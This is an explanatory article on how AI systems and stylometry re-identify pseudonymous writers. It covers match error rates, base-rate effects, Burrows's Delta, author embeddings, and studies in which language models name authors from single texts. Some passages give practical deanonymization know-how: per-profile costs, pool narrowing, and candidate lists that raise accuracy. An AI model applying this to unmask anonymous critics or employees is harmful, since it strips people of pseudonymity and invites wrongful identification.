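# How AI identifies people by writing, voice, gait and typing, and what this does to pseudonymity

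## What pseudonymity protects and how identification is measured

Pseudonymity means acting under a stable name or account that is not publicly tied to one's legal identity. A forum member who has posted for ten years under one invented handle is pseudonymous, as is a novelist with a pen name. A pseudonym lets a person build a reputation or criticise an employer without using their legal name. It also creates a record, because anyone can read all the posts under the same handle together. Beyond what people choose to disclose, they leave patterns in how they write, speak, walk and type, and AI systems can compare those patterns with samples from known people. Linking an unnamed or pseudonymous record to a known person is called re-identification, or deanonymization in much of the research literature.

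*Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) defines anonymity, which is different from pseudonymity, as not being identifiable within a set of people, the "anonymity set". The size of that set depends on who is looking. A newspaper reader may know only that a leaked memo came from one of a company's 50,000 staff, while the manager who circulated the draft knows it came from one of six. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) also describes anonymity as relative to the observer, and adds that a pseudonym protects its owner better when less personal data is attached to it, when the owner uses it rarely and in few contexts, and when the owner uses new, unrelated names for new actions. Most people who keep a pseudonym want roughly the opposite, because building a reputation requires using one name for a long time.

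### Practical obscurity

Few pseudonyms were ever strongly hidden. They were protected by the work it took to find out who was behind them. The usual name for this protection, "practical obscurity", comes from American law. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the FBI must release its criminal-record summary, or rap sheet, on a man named Charles Medico. The people requesting it argued that his privacy interest in the summary was close to zero because the events in it were already public. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a compilation of public records could still be private because the records were hard to compile. It saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary held in one place.

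Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, apply the phrase to online accounts, using it for the assumption that re-identification is possible in theory but too costly to carry out broadly. They argue that this assumption no longer holds because of large language models, mainly because the models lower the cost. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but the team's automated agent needed only $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, somebody can look into thousands of accounts without the good reason they would need to pay an investigator to look into one. The price is better established than the success rate, because the team tested mostly on people who had openly linked their accounts to their real names, and they expect such people to be easier to find than most. For these tests, they removed the direct identifiers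 and then tried to recover the link.

### From sample to decision

Systems that recognise people by writing, voice, gait or typing all work in the same way. They start with a sample, such as a text, a recording, a video clip or a log of keystrokes. Software reduces the sample to features, such as how often a writer uses "whilst" or how long a typist takes between two keys. In newer systems, a neural network instead computes an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for samples from the same person. The system then compares the result with reference data, which are samples known to come from named people, and scores each comparison. Scores above a set threshold count as matches.

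The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the main public tests of face recognition. In an example from NIST (2021), searching a database with a photo returns four candidates: Pat scores 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602 and Zeke 0.707. With a threshold of 3, the system returns only Pat. With 2.5 it returns Pat and Bob, and with 3.5 it returns nobody. Police investigators often set the threshold at zero, take the whole list and leave the choice to a human examiner.

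The same steps apply to text. In the pipeline that Lermen and colleagues built, a language model extracts identifying details, an embedding search finds similar profiles, a stronger model reasons over the shortlist, and a confidence rating is used to decide whether to name anyone. No such system identifies people with certainty, because two samples from the same person never match exactly. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) calls recognition systems "inherently probabilistic, and hence inherently fallible".

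### Verification, identification and their error rates

Verification means deciding whether two samples come from the same person. It takes one comparison, as when a bank checks a caller's voice against the account holder's stored recording. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the similarity threshold for accepting a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

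The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate and the false non-match rate are equal. At that threshold, a system with an equal error rate of 1% accepts one stranger in a hundred. The measure is useful for ranking systems because it combines both errors in one number, but few operators would run a system at that threshold. NIST described a well-known face benchmark scored essentially this way as an easy task, because it tests one-to-one comparison at very high false match rates.

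The older term "false acceptance" also causes confusion because it assumes that the person claims to match. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* explains that someone who truthfully claims not to be in a database is falsely *rejected* when the system wrongly finds a match.

Identification means picking an unknown person out of a candidate pool, the set of people being searched. In closed-set identification, the person is certain to be in the pool. NIST regards real cases as rare and gives two examples: identifying passengers on a cruise ship that has enrolled all of them, and identifying air crash victims from dental records. The usual score for closed-set tests is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person ranks first. It ignores how strong the match was. In NIST's illustration, a search that ranks Pat first would count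 as a full success if he were the right man, even though Bob was nearly as close a match.

In open-set identification, the person may not be in the pool, so the correct answer may be nobody. Rank-1 accuracy gives a system no credit for that answer. The false positive identification rate does, because it measures the share of searches for absent people that return somebody. A system that always returns a fixed number of candidates has a rate of 100%. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of face searches, links false arrests to cases where police acted on the top-ranked face and the person they wanted was not in the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition misidentification, as of March 2026.

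A small false match rate (FMR) becomes a large false positive identification rate as the number of people compared grows. If comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N strangers is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With an FMR of 1%, the chance is about 40% for 50 strangers and 99% for 500.

Two more measures apply when a system may decline to answer. Precision is the share of the system's named matches that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. Researchers often report recall at a fixed precision, such as "recall at 90% precision". Both measures depend on the number of candidates. In one experiment by Lermen and colleagues, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with about 89,000.

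### What a match is worth

How much to trust a particular match depends on whom the system is searching as well as on its error rates. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, illustrate this with a dormitory door that wrongly rejects residents once in 1,000 attempts. If only residents try the door, every rejection is a mistake. If an outsider makes one of every 1,000 attempts, there will be about one wrong rejection and one right one, so half of the rejections are mistakes, even though the door is just as accurate. Pato (2010), in a briefing on biometrics, concludes that error rates alone cannot determine how much confidence a result deserves, because they do not measure how many impostors there are.

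The same arithmetic governs the search for an author. Suppose a test finds the true person 90% of the time and has a false match rate of 1%. A company has 50 employees, and one of them wrote an unsigned post. The test flags the author with probability 0.9. It also compares the post with 49 innocent people and wrongly flags 1% of them, which makes 0.49 false matches on average. Over many such searches, the share of flagged people who are the author is

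0.9 / (0.9 + 0.49) ≈ 65%.

Now run the same test on 100,000 people, one of whom is the author. The expected number of false matches is 99,999 × 0.01, or about 1,000, and the share becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09%.

Fewer than one flagged person in a thousand is the author. In both cases, the test could be advertised as "90% accurate, 1% false matches".

A stricter threshold means fewer false matches but more missed true ones. The table starts with the same test and then tightens the threshold. Its hit rates are invented for illustration, since the real trade-off differs from system to system.

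| Finds the author | False match rate | Flagged person is the author, pool of 50 | Flagged person is the author, pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 65% | 0.09% |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 7% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 83% |

In the small pool, a modestly stricter test is enough to make a flag nearly conclusive. In the large pool, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 still flags about ten innocent people. A draft of NIST's digital identity guidelines tightened its requirement from 1 in 1,000 to that rate, Biometric Update reported. The rate suits a login, where the system makes one comparison, but not a search through a city. For a flag in the large pool to be 83% likely to be correct, the test has to miss half of all authors. That may not matter to someone looking for any pseudonymous critic, but it would matter to someone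 looking for a particular one.

Operators choose the threshold based on how many staff they have to review matches and how likely a search is to have a true match. In a NIST example, a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and staff to review ten cases an hour could handle false alarms on 2.4% of searches. A watchlist in a public place needs a high threshold because it involves many searches and few true matches. The threshold can be lower for a theft from a hotel room that may be an inside job, since there is one search, a short list of staff and a good chance that the culprit is on it. Unmasking an employee resembles the hotel case. Someone who knows that the writer attended a certain meeting can narrow the pool before running any software. Cutting the pool from 100,000 people to 50 helps a mediocre test more than a hundredfold improvement in its false match rate.

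The example assumed that the author was in the pool. If the odds are only even that the author works at the company at all, the 65% drops to about 48%. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the chance that the person sought is in the pool, R the share of findable people whom the system names correctly, W the share of findable people for whom it names someone else, and F the share of absent people for whom it names anyone. Then

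precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

They call W a "false match rate", but they count it per search, whereas NIST counts false matches per comparison, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If R = 50% and W = F = 5%, precision is 91% when everyone sought is in the pool, 50% when one in ten is, and 9% when one in a hundred is.

An attacker can do better at long odds by declining to name anyone in most cases. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had an answer, their method would still identify about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. That estimate rests on very little data. The team ran about 5,000 searches for people who were not in the pool, and at those odds a single wrong name would have cut precision to about 4%, so the strictest threshold must have produced no false positives. But the true false positive rate could still be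 a few in 10,000, in which case nearly all the names would be wrong. The problem is worse in smaller studies. A study with 100 volunteers has only 4,950 pairs of different people, far too few to show a false match rate of one in a million.

### How behaviour differs from a password or a face

Behavioural biometrics means identifying people by how they do something. CSIAC's *What are behavioral biometrics?* (2025), a primer from a US Defense Department information centre, lists typing patterns, walking styles, mouse movements, voice inflection and touchscreen gestures. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international vocabulary for the field, biological and behavioural characteristics cannot be completely separated, since even a fingerprint image depends on how a person presents the finger.

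People disclose a password deliberately, but they reveal their writing style whenever they write and their gait whenever they walk, without meaning to, so an observer need not steal anything. A person can hide their face by covering it or staying out of view of the camera, but a pseudonymous writer has to write. Habits are also hard to change, whereas a password can be replaced in a minute. This weakens the advice to pick fresh, unrelated pseudonyms, because a writer keeps the same habits under a new name.

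Behaviour also changes over time, which makes a person harder to identify. Pato's briefing lists this change among the sources of uncertainty and describes the distinctiveness and stability of biometric traits as poorly understood at large scales. The CSIAC primer is less cautious, calling behavioural patterns unique to the individual and extremely hard to replicate, but it gives no error rates. A test that collects both samples in one sitting doesn't capture change over time, so its error rates will usually be lower than those of a search that compares this month's writing with reference data from five years ago.

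## Matching writing style to a list of known authors

Stylometry measures writing style to identify who wrote a text. One of its earliest statistical successes involved the Federalist Papers, essays in favour of the US Constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the shared pseudonym "Publius". Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted ordinary words in the essays. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever did, and on this and similar evidence Mosteller and Wallace attributed the twelve to Madison. They had two candidates, plenty of text, one subject and one period, and someone trying to unmask a forum account rarely has any of these advantages.

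### Counting words and measuring distance

The classical method turns each text into a row of numbers. Many are frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which people use on any subject and seldom choose deliberately. Others are frequencies of character n-grams, runs of a few characters such as "ing" or a comma and the space after it, which reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation. Researchers can also use grammar software to count sentence structures. Each feature carries little information, so a profile combines hundreds of them. Narayanan's *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) notes that a person's preference between "since" and "because" typically gives less than one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

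The most established way of comparing these rows is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002. The researcher takes the n most frequent words in a collection of texts and calculates how often each text uses each word. Those frequencies then have to be standardised, because "the" is so common that small fluctuations in it would swamp everything else. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, found that without this step, words below about the hundredth rank hardly affected the result. Standardising means subtracting the collection's mean frequency μ for the word from the text's frequency p, and dividing by the standard deviation σ:

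z = (p − μ) / σ

Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts:

Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(T₁) − zᵢ(T₂)|

The method attributes the unknown text to the candidate whose writing has the smallest Delta from it. The invented example below uses three words and two candidates, and gives frequencies per thousand words with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Unknown text | Author A | Author B |
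|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 57 (−0.3) | 64 (0.4) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 32 (0.4) | 34 (0.8) | 31 (0.2) |
| upon | 2 | 1 | 3 (1.0) | 2.9 (0.9) | 0.5 (−1.5) |

For author A, Delta is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.43. For author B, it is (0.1 + 0.2 + 2.5) / 3 = 0.93, so the method picks A. Comparing raw frequencies would have pointed to B, whose gaps add up to 4.5 against A's 10.1, because B uses "the" at nearly the same rate as the unknown text.

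The sum also shows which words contributed most to the result, in this case "upon". Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, used this property to list the Russian words and phrases that distinguish Tolstoy (translated, "years ago") from Dostoevsky ("some sort of", "somehow"). They also point out a weakness, which is that μ and σ depend on the other texts in the collection, so the choice of comparison texts affects the distance between two authors.

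The method works very well on whole novels. Evert and colleagues sorted 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages, and a variant called Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between two rows of z-scores, grouped most of the books correctly by author. But a forum post may have only fifty words, compared with tens of thousands in a novel.

### The test on 100,000 blogs

Until 2012, stylometry based on style alone had distinguished at most about 300 authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) raised this to 100,000 in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They removed three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had software rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The software used about 1,200 features per post, including function words and sentence structure, but no features tied to subject matter.

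The top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% by chance. In 35% of cases the right blog was among the top 20, a list short enough for a person to check by hand. With 40 to 50 known posts per author instead of the average 20, the top guess was right 30–35% of the time. The team also let the software decline to answer when its confidence was low. The answers it did give were then right over 80% of the time, but the share of authors it identified halved, to about 10%.

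Those posts came from the same blog as the reference data. For a harder test, closer to a pseudonymous writer's situation, the team found about 2,000 pairs of blogs that belonged to one person, using Google profiles that listed both. It treated one blog of each pair as anonymous and searched for the other among 99,999. The top guess was right about 12% of the time. Letting the software abstain raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall, so in 2012 it could correctly name roughly one such writer in sixteen, and nearly half the names it gave were wrong. Changing one's style by hand also appeared to be enough to defeat it.

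### Learned embeddings

Newer systems learn their own features. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a neural network that turns a set of texts into one embedding. A widely used version was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024).

The training method is contrastive learning. Each step takes a batch of texts from many authors, including two texts from each. The network computes an embedding for every text, and software scores how similar each pair is. For a given text, training then tries to reduce this quantity:

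loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the other text by the same author, each s⁻ is the similarity to a text by somebody else, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the most similar texts by other people count. Suppose τ is 1, the same-author text scores 2, and two texts by other people score 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39 / 11.11, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the same-author score to 4, the loss falls to 0.07. Over millions of steps, training moves texts by the same person closer together and texts by different people further apart. The network can then match texts to authors it never saw in training, so adding someone to the candidate pool requires only samples of their writing.

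*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blog posts, which it had not been trained on. LUAR's AUC, the chance that a same-author pair scores higher than a pair by two different people, was 0.76 from one post and 0.96 from five. Guessing gives 0.5, and a simple word-matching baseline got 0.54. However, an embedding does not show which words, such as "upon", led to a match. Readable style features are easier to explain, but in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), a set of them scored consistently below every neural model.

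General-purpose language models can also compare texts directly. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) gave models one text and a mixed set of others, without author profiles, and asked which were by the same person. With 50 machine-learning abstracts by five researchers, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 53% of the time when the prompt told it to ignore topic and 70% without that instruction, compared with 18% for random choice. Each figure averages only ten groups of papers, and results varied widely between groups, so the gap between the two prompts is weak evidence that the instruction made a difference.

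AIDBench's results are now out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named a co-author for 76% of 34 recent papers without a list of candidates. Smaller open models still do poorly when given only a list of names. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three models was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing.

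The broadest recent test of embeddings is *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), which ran 47 neural models, with no extra training for the task, on texts in ten languages. At judging whether two texts shared an author, the best model had an equal error rate of 7.6%. When the models searched 21,808 texts for another one by the same author, the best put a right answer in its top five only 26% of the time. At a 7.6% false match rate, a search of that size would wrongly accept about 1,660 texts. The 7.6% figure also overstates how well the models recognise style, because the pool mixes languages and a Korean post is easy to tell from a Spanish one. Character n-grams, an older method, reached 20% in the same search.

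### What breaks the match

Short texts are the most obvious obstacle to matching an author. In AuthBench, one model ranked a same-author text in its top five 14% of the time for texts of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and 54% of the time for texts of more than 500. Scores differed even more by genre, and the best were 84% for research papers and 9% for media reviews. The genres also differ in length and source, so genre alone may not explain the gap.

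Matching is harder still when the known and unknown texts come from different genres. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the leading methods of the time did worse when the known and unknown writing came from different platforms. Newer methods have recovered part of the loss. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people on a German fan fiction site and tested how well models could tell whether two texts shared an author. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. A language model that they trained on reviews scored 0.89 on reviews, but about 0.2 lower when they trained it on stories or forum posts instead. After training on a mixture, it scored 0.77 when one text was a review and the other a forum post, about the same as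 when both were forum posts. On English pairs of news articles and tweets, the team raised the best published score from 0.80 to 0.87.

Matching also becomes less accurate as the time between two texts grows. Kiefer and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. A program that always answers "same author" scores 0.67 on an evenly split set of pairs, so after a decade the method did little better than this baseline. For stories and forum posts, F1 fell by only about 0.08, but from a lower starting score. The team found no drop for texts written since ChatGPT's release, but this offers little reassurance to anyone relying on the method, because nobody knows how many of these writers used AI, and fan fiction communities tend to dislike it.

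Texts written by several people are harder to match to one author, and the person named on a document may have written little of it. When Wen and colleagues kept only papers on which the candidate was first author, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice among five authors was right 67% of the time, up from 53%. A company memo edited by three colleagues poses the same problem.

Topic is a subtler problem. Someone who posts about beekeeping under one name probably does so under another, so a network trained to link the two accounts may learn to recognize the subject instead of the writing style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) notes that completely separating style from topic may be impossible. A shared topic can be a useful clue for an investigator, but it also produces false matches between strangers with the same hobby. Wen and colleagues tested this using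 same-author pairs with different topics and different-author pairs with the same topic. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 74% when half the pairs were true matches and 46% when a quarter were.

Careful training helps AI match texts to their authors. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on pairs of texts by the same author that were as different in subject as possible. The system uses embeddings to draw up a shortlist, then a second model reads the unknown text alongside each candidate. The researchers tested it on a US intelligence research programme's benchmark, which has tens of thousands of authors and known and unknown texts that always differ in genre and topic. The share of searches that put a correct match in the top eight was 22 percentage points higher than the previous best system's for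 longer texts and 34 points higher for shorter ones.

In both that benchmark and the 2012 blog test, the true author was always on the list. Delta and embedding searches always have a nearest author, even when the true one is missing. When the software in the blog test could abstain, it named a wrong author in about 2.5% of searches. If it had also named someone in 2.5% of searches for authors not on the list, and only one in ten of the people sought had been on the list, 29% of the names it gave would have been right instead of 80%.

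Getting the author onto the list can be the hardest step. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that read news articles and proposed 20 possible authors for each. The real author was among the 20 for 1.2% of articles when the agent used web search and its own knowledge, and for 78% when it had a prepared database of journalists and their past articles. An employer with an archive of staff email already has a similar database of its employees' writing.

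### Style as evidence

In the best-known modern unmasking, the *Sunday Times* received a tip in 2013 that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, and asked the computer scientist Patrick Juola to check. He compared the book with a novel by Rowling and novels by three other British crime writers, using word lengths, the hundred most common words, pairs of adjacent words and four-character sequences. Word length alone barely separated Rowling from P. D. James, but Rowling was the only candidate who fitted on every measure. Juola treated the results as support for the tip, not proof, and Rowling then confirmed that she had written the book. Juola had whole novels to compare, a disputed book by a single author, and a short list of candidates that came from a human source.

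Courts ask for more than a nearest match. US federal judges applying the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision consider whether a method has been tested and published, whether it has a known error rate and standards for its use, and whether specialists accept it. The error rate is hard to establish because it depends on the length, genre and age of the texts. A rate measured on novels is a poor guide to text messages, so an expert needs to test the method on material like that in the case. Kiefer and colleagues warn against treating a system's output as definitive evidence. They consider the popular comparison with a fingerprint misleading because style changes with audience and time.

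Many forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed similarity is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. The court can then weigh it with the other evidence, including how many other people could have written the text. An employer looking for the writer of an anonymous post can act on a match without considering any of that evidence.

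## Naming the author of a single text with a language model

Stylometry needs samples of writing by everyone who might be the author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the week after Anthropic released it, and asking who wrote them. The model named her, although she had given it no list of candidates and no other samples of her writing.

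The draft was the opening of a column about a Ukrainian television comedy. From the same draft, OpenAI's ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Chatbots can store information about their users, so Piper ran the test in incognito mode and through the interface that programmers use, and asked a friend to try it on his computer. Claude named her each time. Because a political column greatly reduces the number of likely authors, she then tested writing that was less like her published work. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and her college application essay from 15 years earlier.

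Other people soon tried it. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, whom the same model named from 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years before, and from as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. McArdle and Piper both have large public archives. Patrick Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that the model named him from two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move. He had written them that month and believes he had barely mentioned the sport online before.

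Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude could not name them. For one friend's messages in a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. This weakens her own result somewhat, because a model that answers "Kelsey Piper" whenever a text sounds like her circle would pass every test she ran on her own writing. To distinguish recognition from a habit of guessing the same name, a test needs to include many authors and count the wrong guesses.

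### How a name gets into the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A lot of web text carries a name, such as the byline on an article or the username beside a comment. The model predicts the words after a name better if its weights reflect what that person writes about and how. If a name appears often enough, training therefore links it to certain subjects and habits of phrasing.

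When asked who wrote a new text, a trained language model produces the name that its weights connect most strongly with that kind of writing, without searching an archive of articles. The candidates are, in effect, everyone whose writing influenced those weights during training, so the person asking needs no reference data.

AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can test this account only indirectly. One experiment in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, a December 2026 paper by a team led from the University of Maryland, comes fairly close to a direct test. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit accounts. It asked the model to write two comments in each user's style, then showed it those comments and asked who had written them. Of the 166 accounts that the model reported as familiar and had already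 identified from real comments, it recognised its own imitations of 74 (45%). It recognised none of its imitations of the 149 accounts that it had neither reported as familiar nor identified. The model's weights evidently contain rough information about some users, enough for it to imitate and recognise them.

### A test on texts the models had not read

A model might name the author of a published text only because its training data included that text with the name attached. The Maryland-led team therefore collected 18,677 texts that had either never been posted publicly or appeared too recently to be used in training.

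The private texts are peer reviews, the anonymous assessments that researchers write of each other's papers. The main set has 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which. Hal Daumé III, a member of the team who had been a programme co-chair of that conference, ran the experiments on these reviews himself, with ethics approval, and did not show the reviews to his co-authors. Six researchers volunteered another 398 reviews that they had written.

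The recent texts all went online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. They are signed reviews from 47 journals, papers on language technology, short fiction, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The team removed bylines, usernames, acknowledgements and links to personal pages. It tested Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic's Claude family, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public. Each model was given one text at a time, without tools or web access, and was asked to name the author, or the username for Reddit comments. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model attributed correctly.

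| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (private) | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteered reviews (private) | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
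| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The most striking result came from the ICML reviews, where the strongest model named the reviewer more than half the time from a single six-year-old review. The scoring for this set accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, but exact matching still gave 50.2%. Fable 5.2 came out shortly after the team finished collecting the recent texts, so the last stages of its training could in principle have included some of them. That cannot explain its results on the private reviews, where it did best.

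Fable 5.2 scored low on signed journal reviews because many of them appear to be AI-generated. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 770 of the 1,559, and the model named the reviewer of only 3.5% of those. It reached 39% on the rest and 78% on 90 reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, which attract prominent experts. The results on papers are generous because naming any one co-author counted as correct.

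Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Both groups are small, and the longer stories may come from better-known writers. In the volunteered set, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter notes that summarise other people's reviews. Only two people wrote all the meta-reviews, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

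An attacker who has a list of candidates does even better. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, though not who reviewed which paper. The team gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on that list and told it to choose from them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so it included the true reviewer for only 84.1% of the reviews. The model named the right person for about nine in ten of those.

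### Familiarity with the writer

A model's success depends mostly on whether it is familiar with the writer. In separate calls, the team gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unfamiliar.

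These ratings predicted success better than the outside measures of exposure that the team tried. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's rating separated those it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.78 for the number of posts in the previous year. One model's rating also predicted another's accuracy, as would be expected if the companies train on much the same public text. For the ICML reviewers, the team counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. That count correlated modestly with Fable 5.2's success (0.31), but more strongly than a reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11) did.

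Accounts with low ratings can still be identified. Gemini 4 Argon rated most Reddit accounts below 1.5 and identified the author of only 6% of their comments, but there were so many of these accounts that they made up 70 of its 126 correct answers. More reasoning can also improve accuracy. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. The team tested the effect of this on 442 comments from 216 accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, its accuracy was about 90% at every setting. For those it rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. For those it rated as unfamiliar, accuracy stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%.

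The paper compares this to answering factual questions, where extra reasoning helps a model retrieve rare facts more than common ones. On that view, the weights already contain some information about a minor poster, and reasoning helps retrieve it. The size of Fable 5.2's gain is uncertain because its comparison included only 19 slightly known accounts. Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on their slightly known accounts.

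### How far to trust the name

Each model also had to give a confidence level with its answer. Across the 3,143 recent texts, a quarter of Fable 5.2's answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. That quarter contained about four-fifths of its correct answers, and only about 7% of the other answers were right. A user can therefore discard the low-confidence answers and keep most of the correct ones. Both Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

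At the same cut-off, 76% of Opus 5.5's answers were right, compared with about 52% for Argon and Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence but was right 5% of the time, so its confidence is useless for this purpose.

The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts. The test included many published scientists, fiction writers and regular Reddit posters. In a collection with a tenth as many recognisable writers, the confident correct answers would fall from about 22 per hundred texts to about 2. If the confident wrong answers stayed at roughly 3 per hundred, only about 39% of confident answers would be right. Nobody has measured whether the wrong answers would stay at that rate, and a well-calibrated model might be less confident. Still, an employer who pasted in complaints from an ordinary workforce should not expect 87% of the confident answers to be right.

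Asking the model the same question several times can also help show whether its answer is right. Five separate runs of Fable 5.2 on the Reddit comments all scored between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same name all five times for only a third of the comments. When it did, it was right 77% of the time. Wrong answers tended to change from run to run.

### Style and subject

The models go beyond stylometry and use anything in the text that points to a person, such as self-citations. Of the 1,559 signed journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of those, compared with 17% of the others. Because so few reviews had self-citations, about three-quarters of the model's correct answers came from reviews without them. For papers the gap was smaller, at 72% with self-citations and 42% without.

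The team also tested how well a model could identify authors from subject alone. It gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of each of 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled as human-written. Given five keywords, the model had to name two researchers who work on the problem, and one of them was a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model had the full text and was asked who wrote it.

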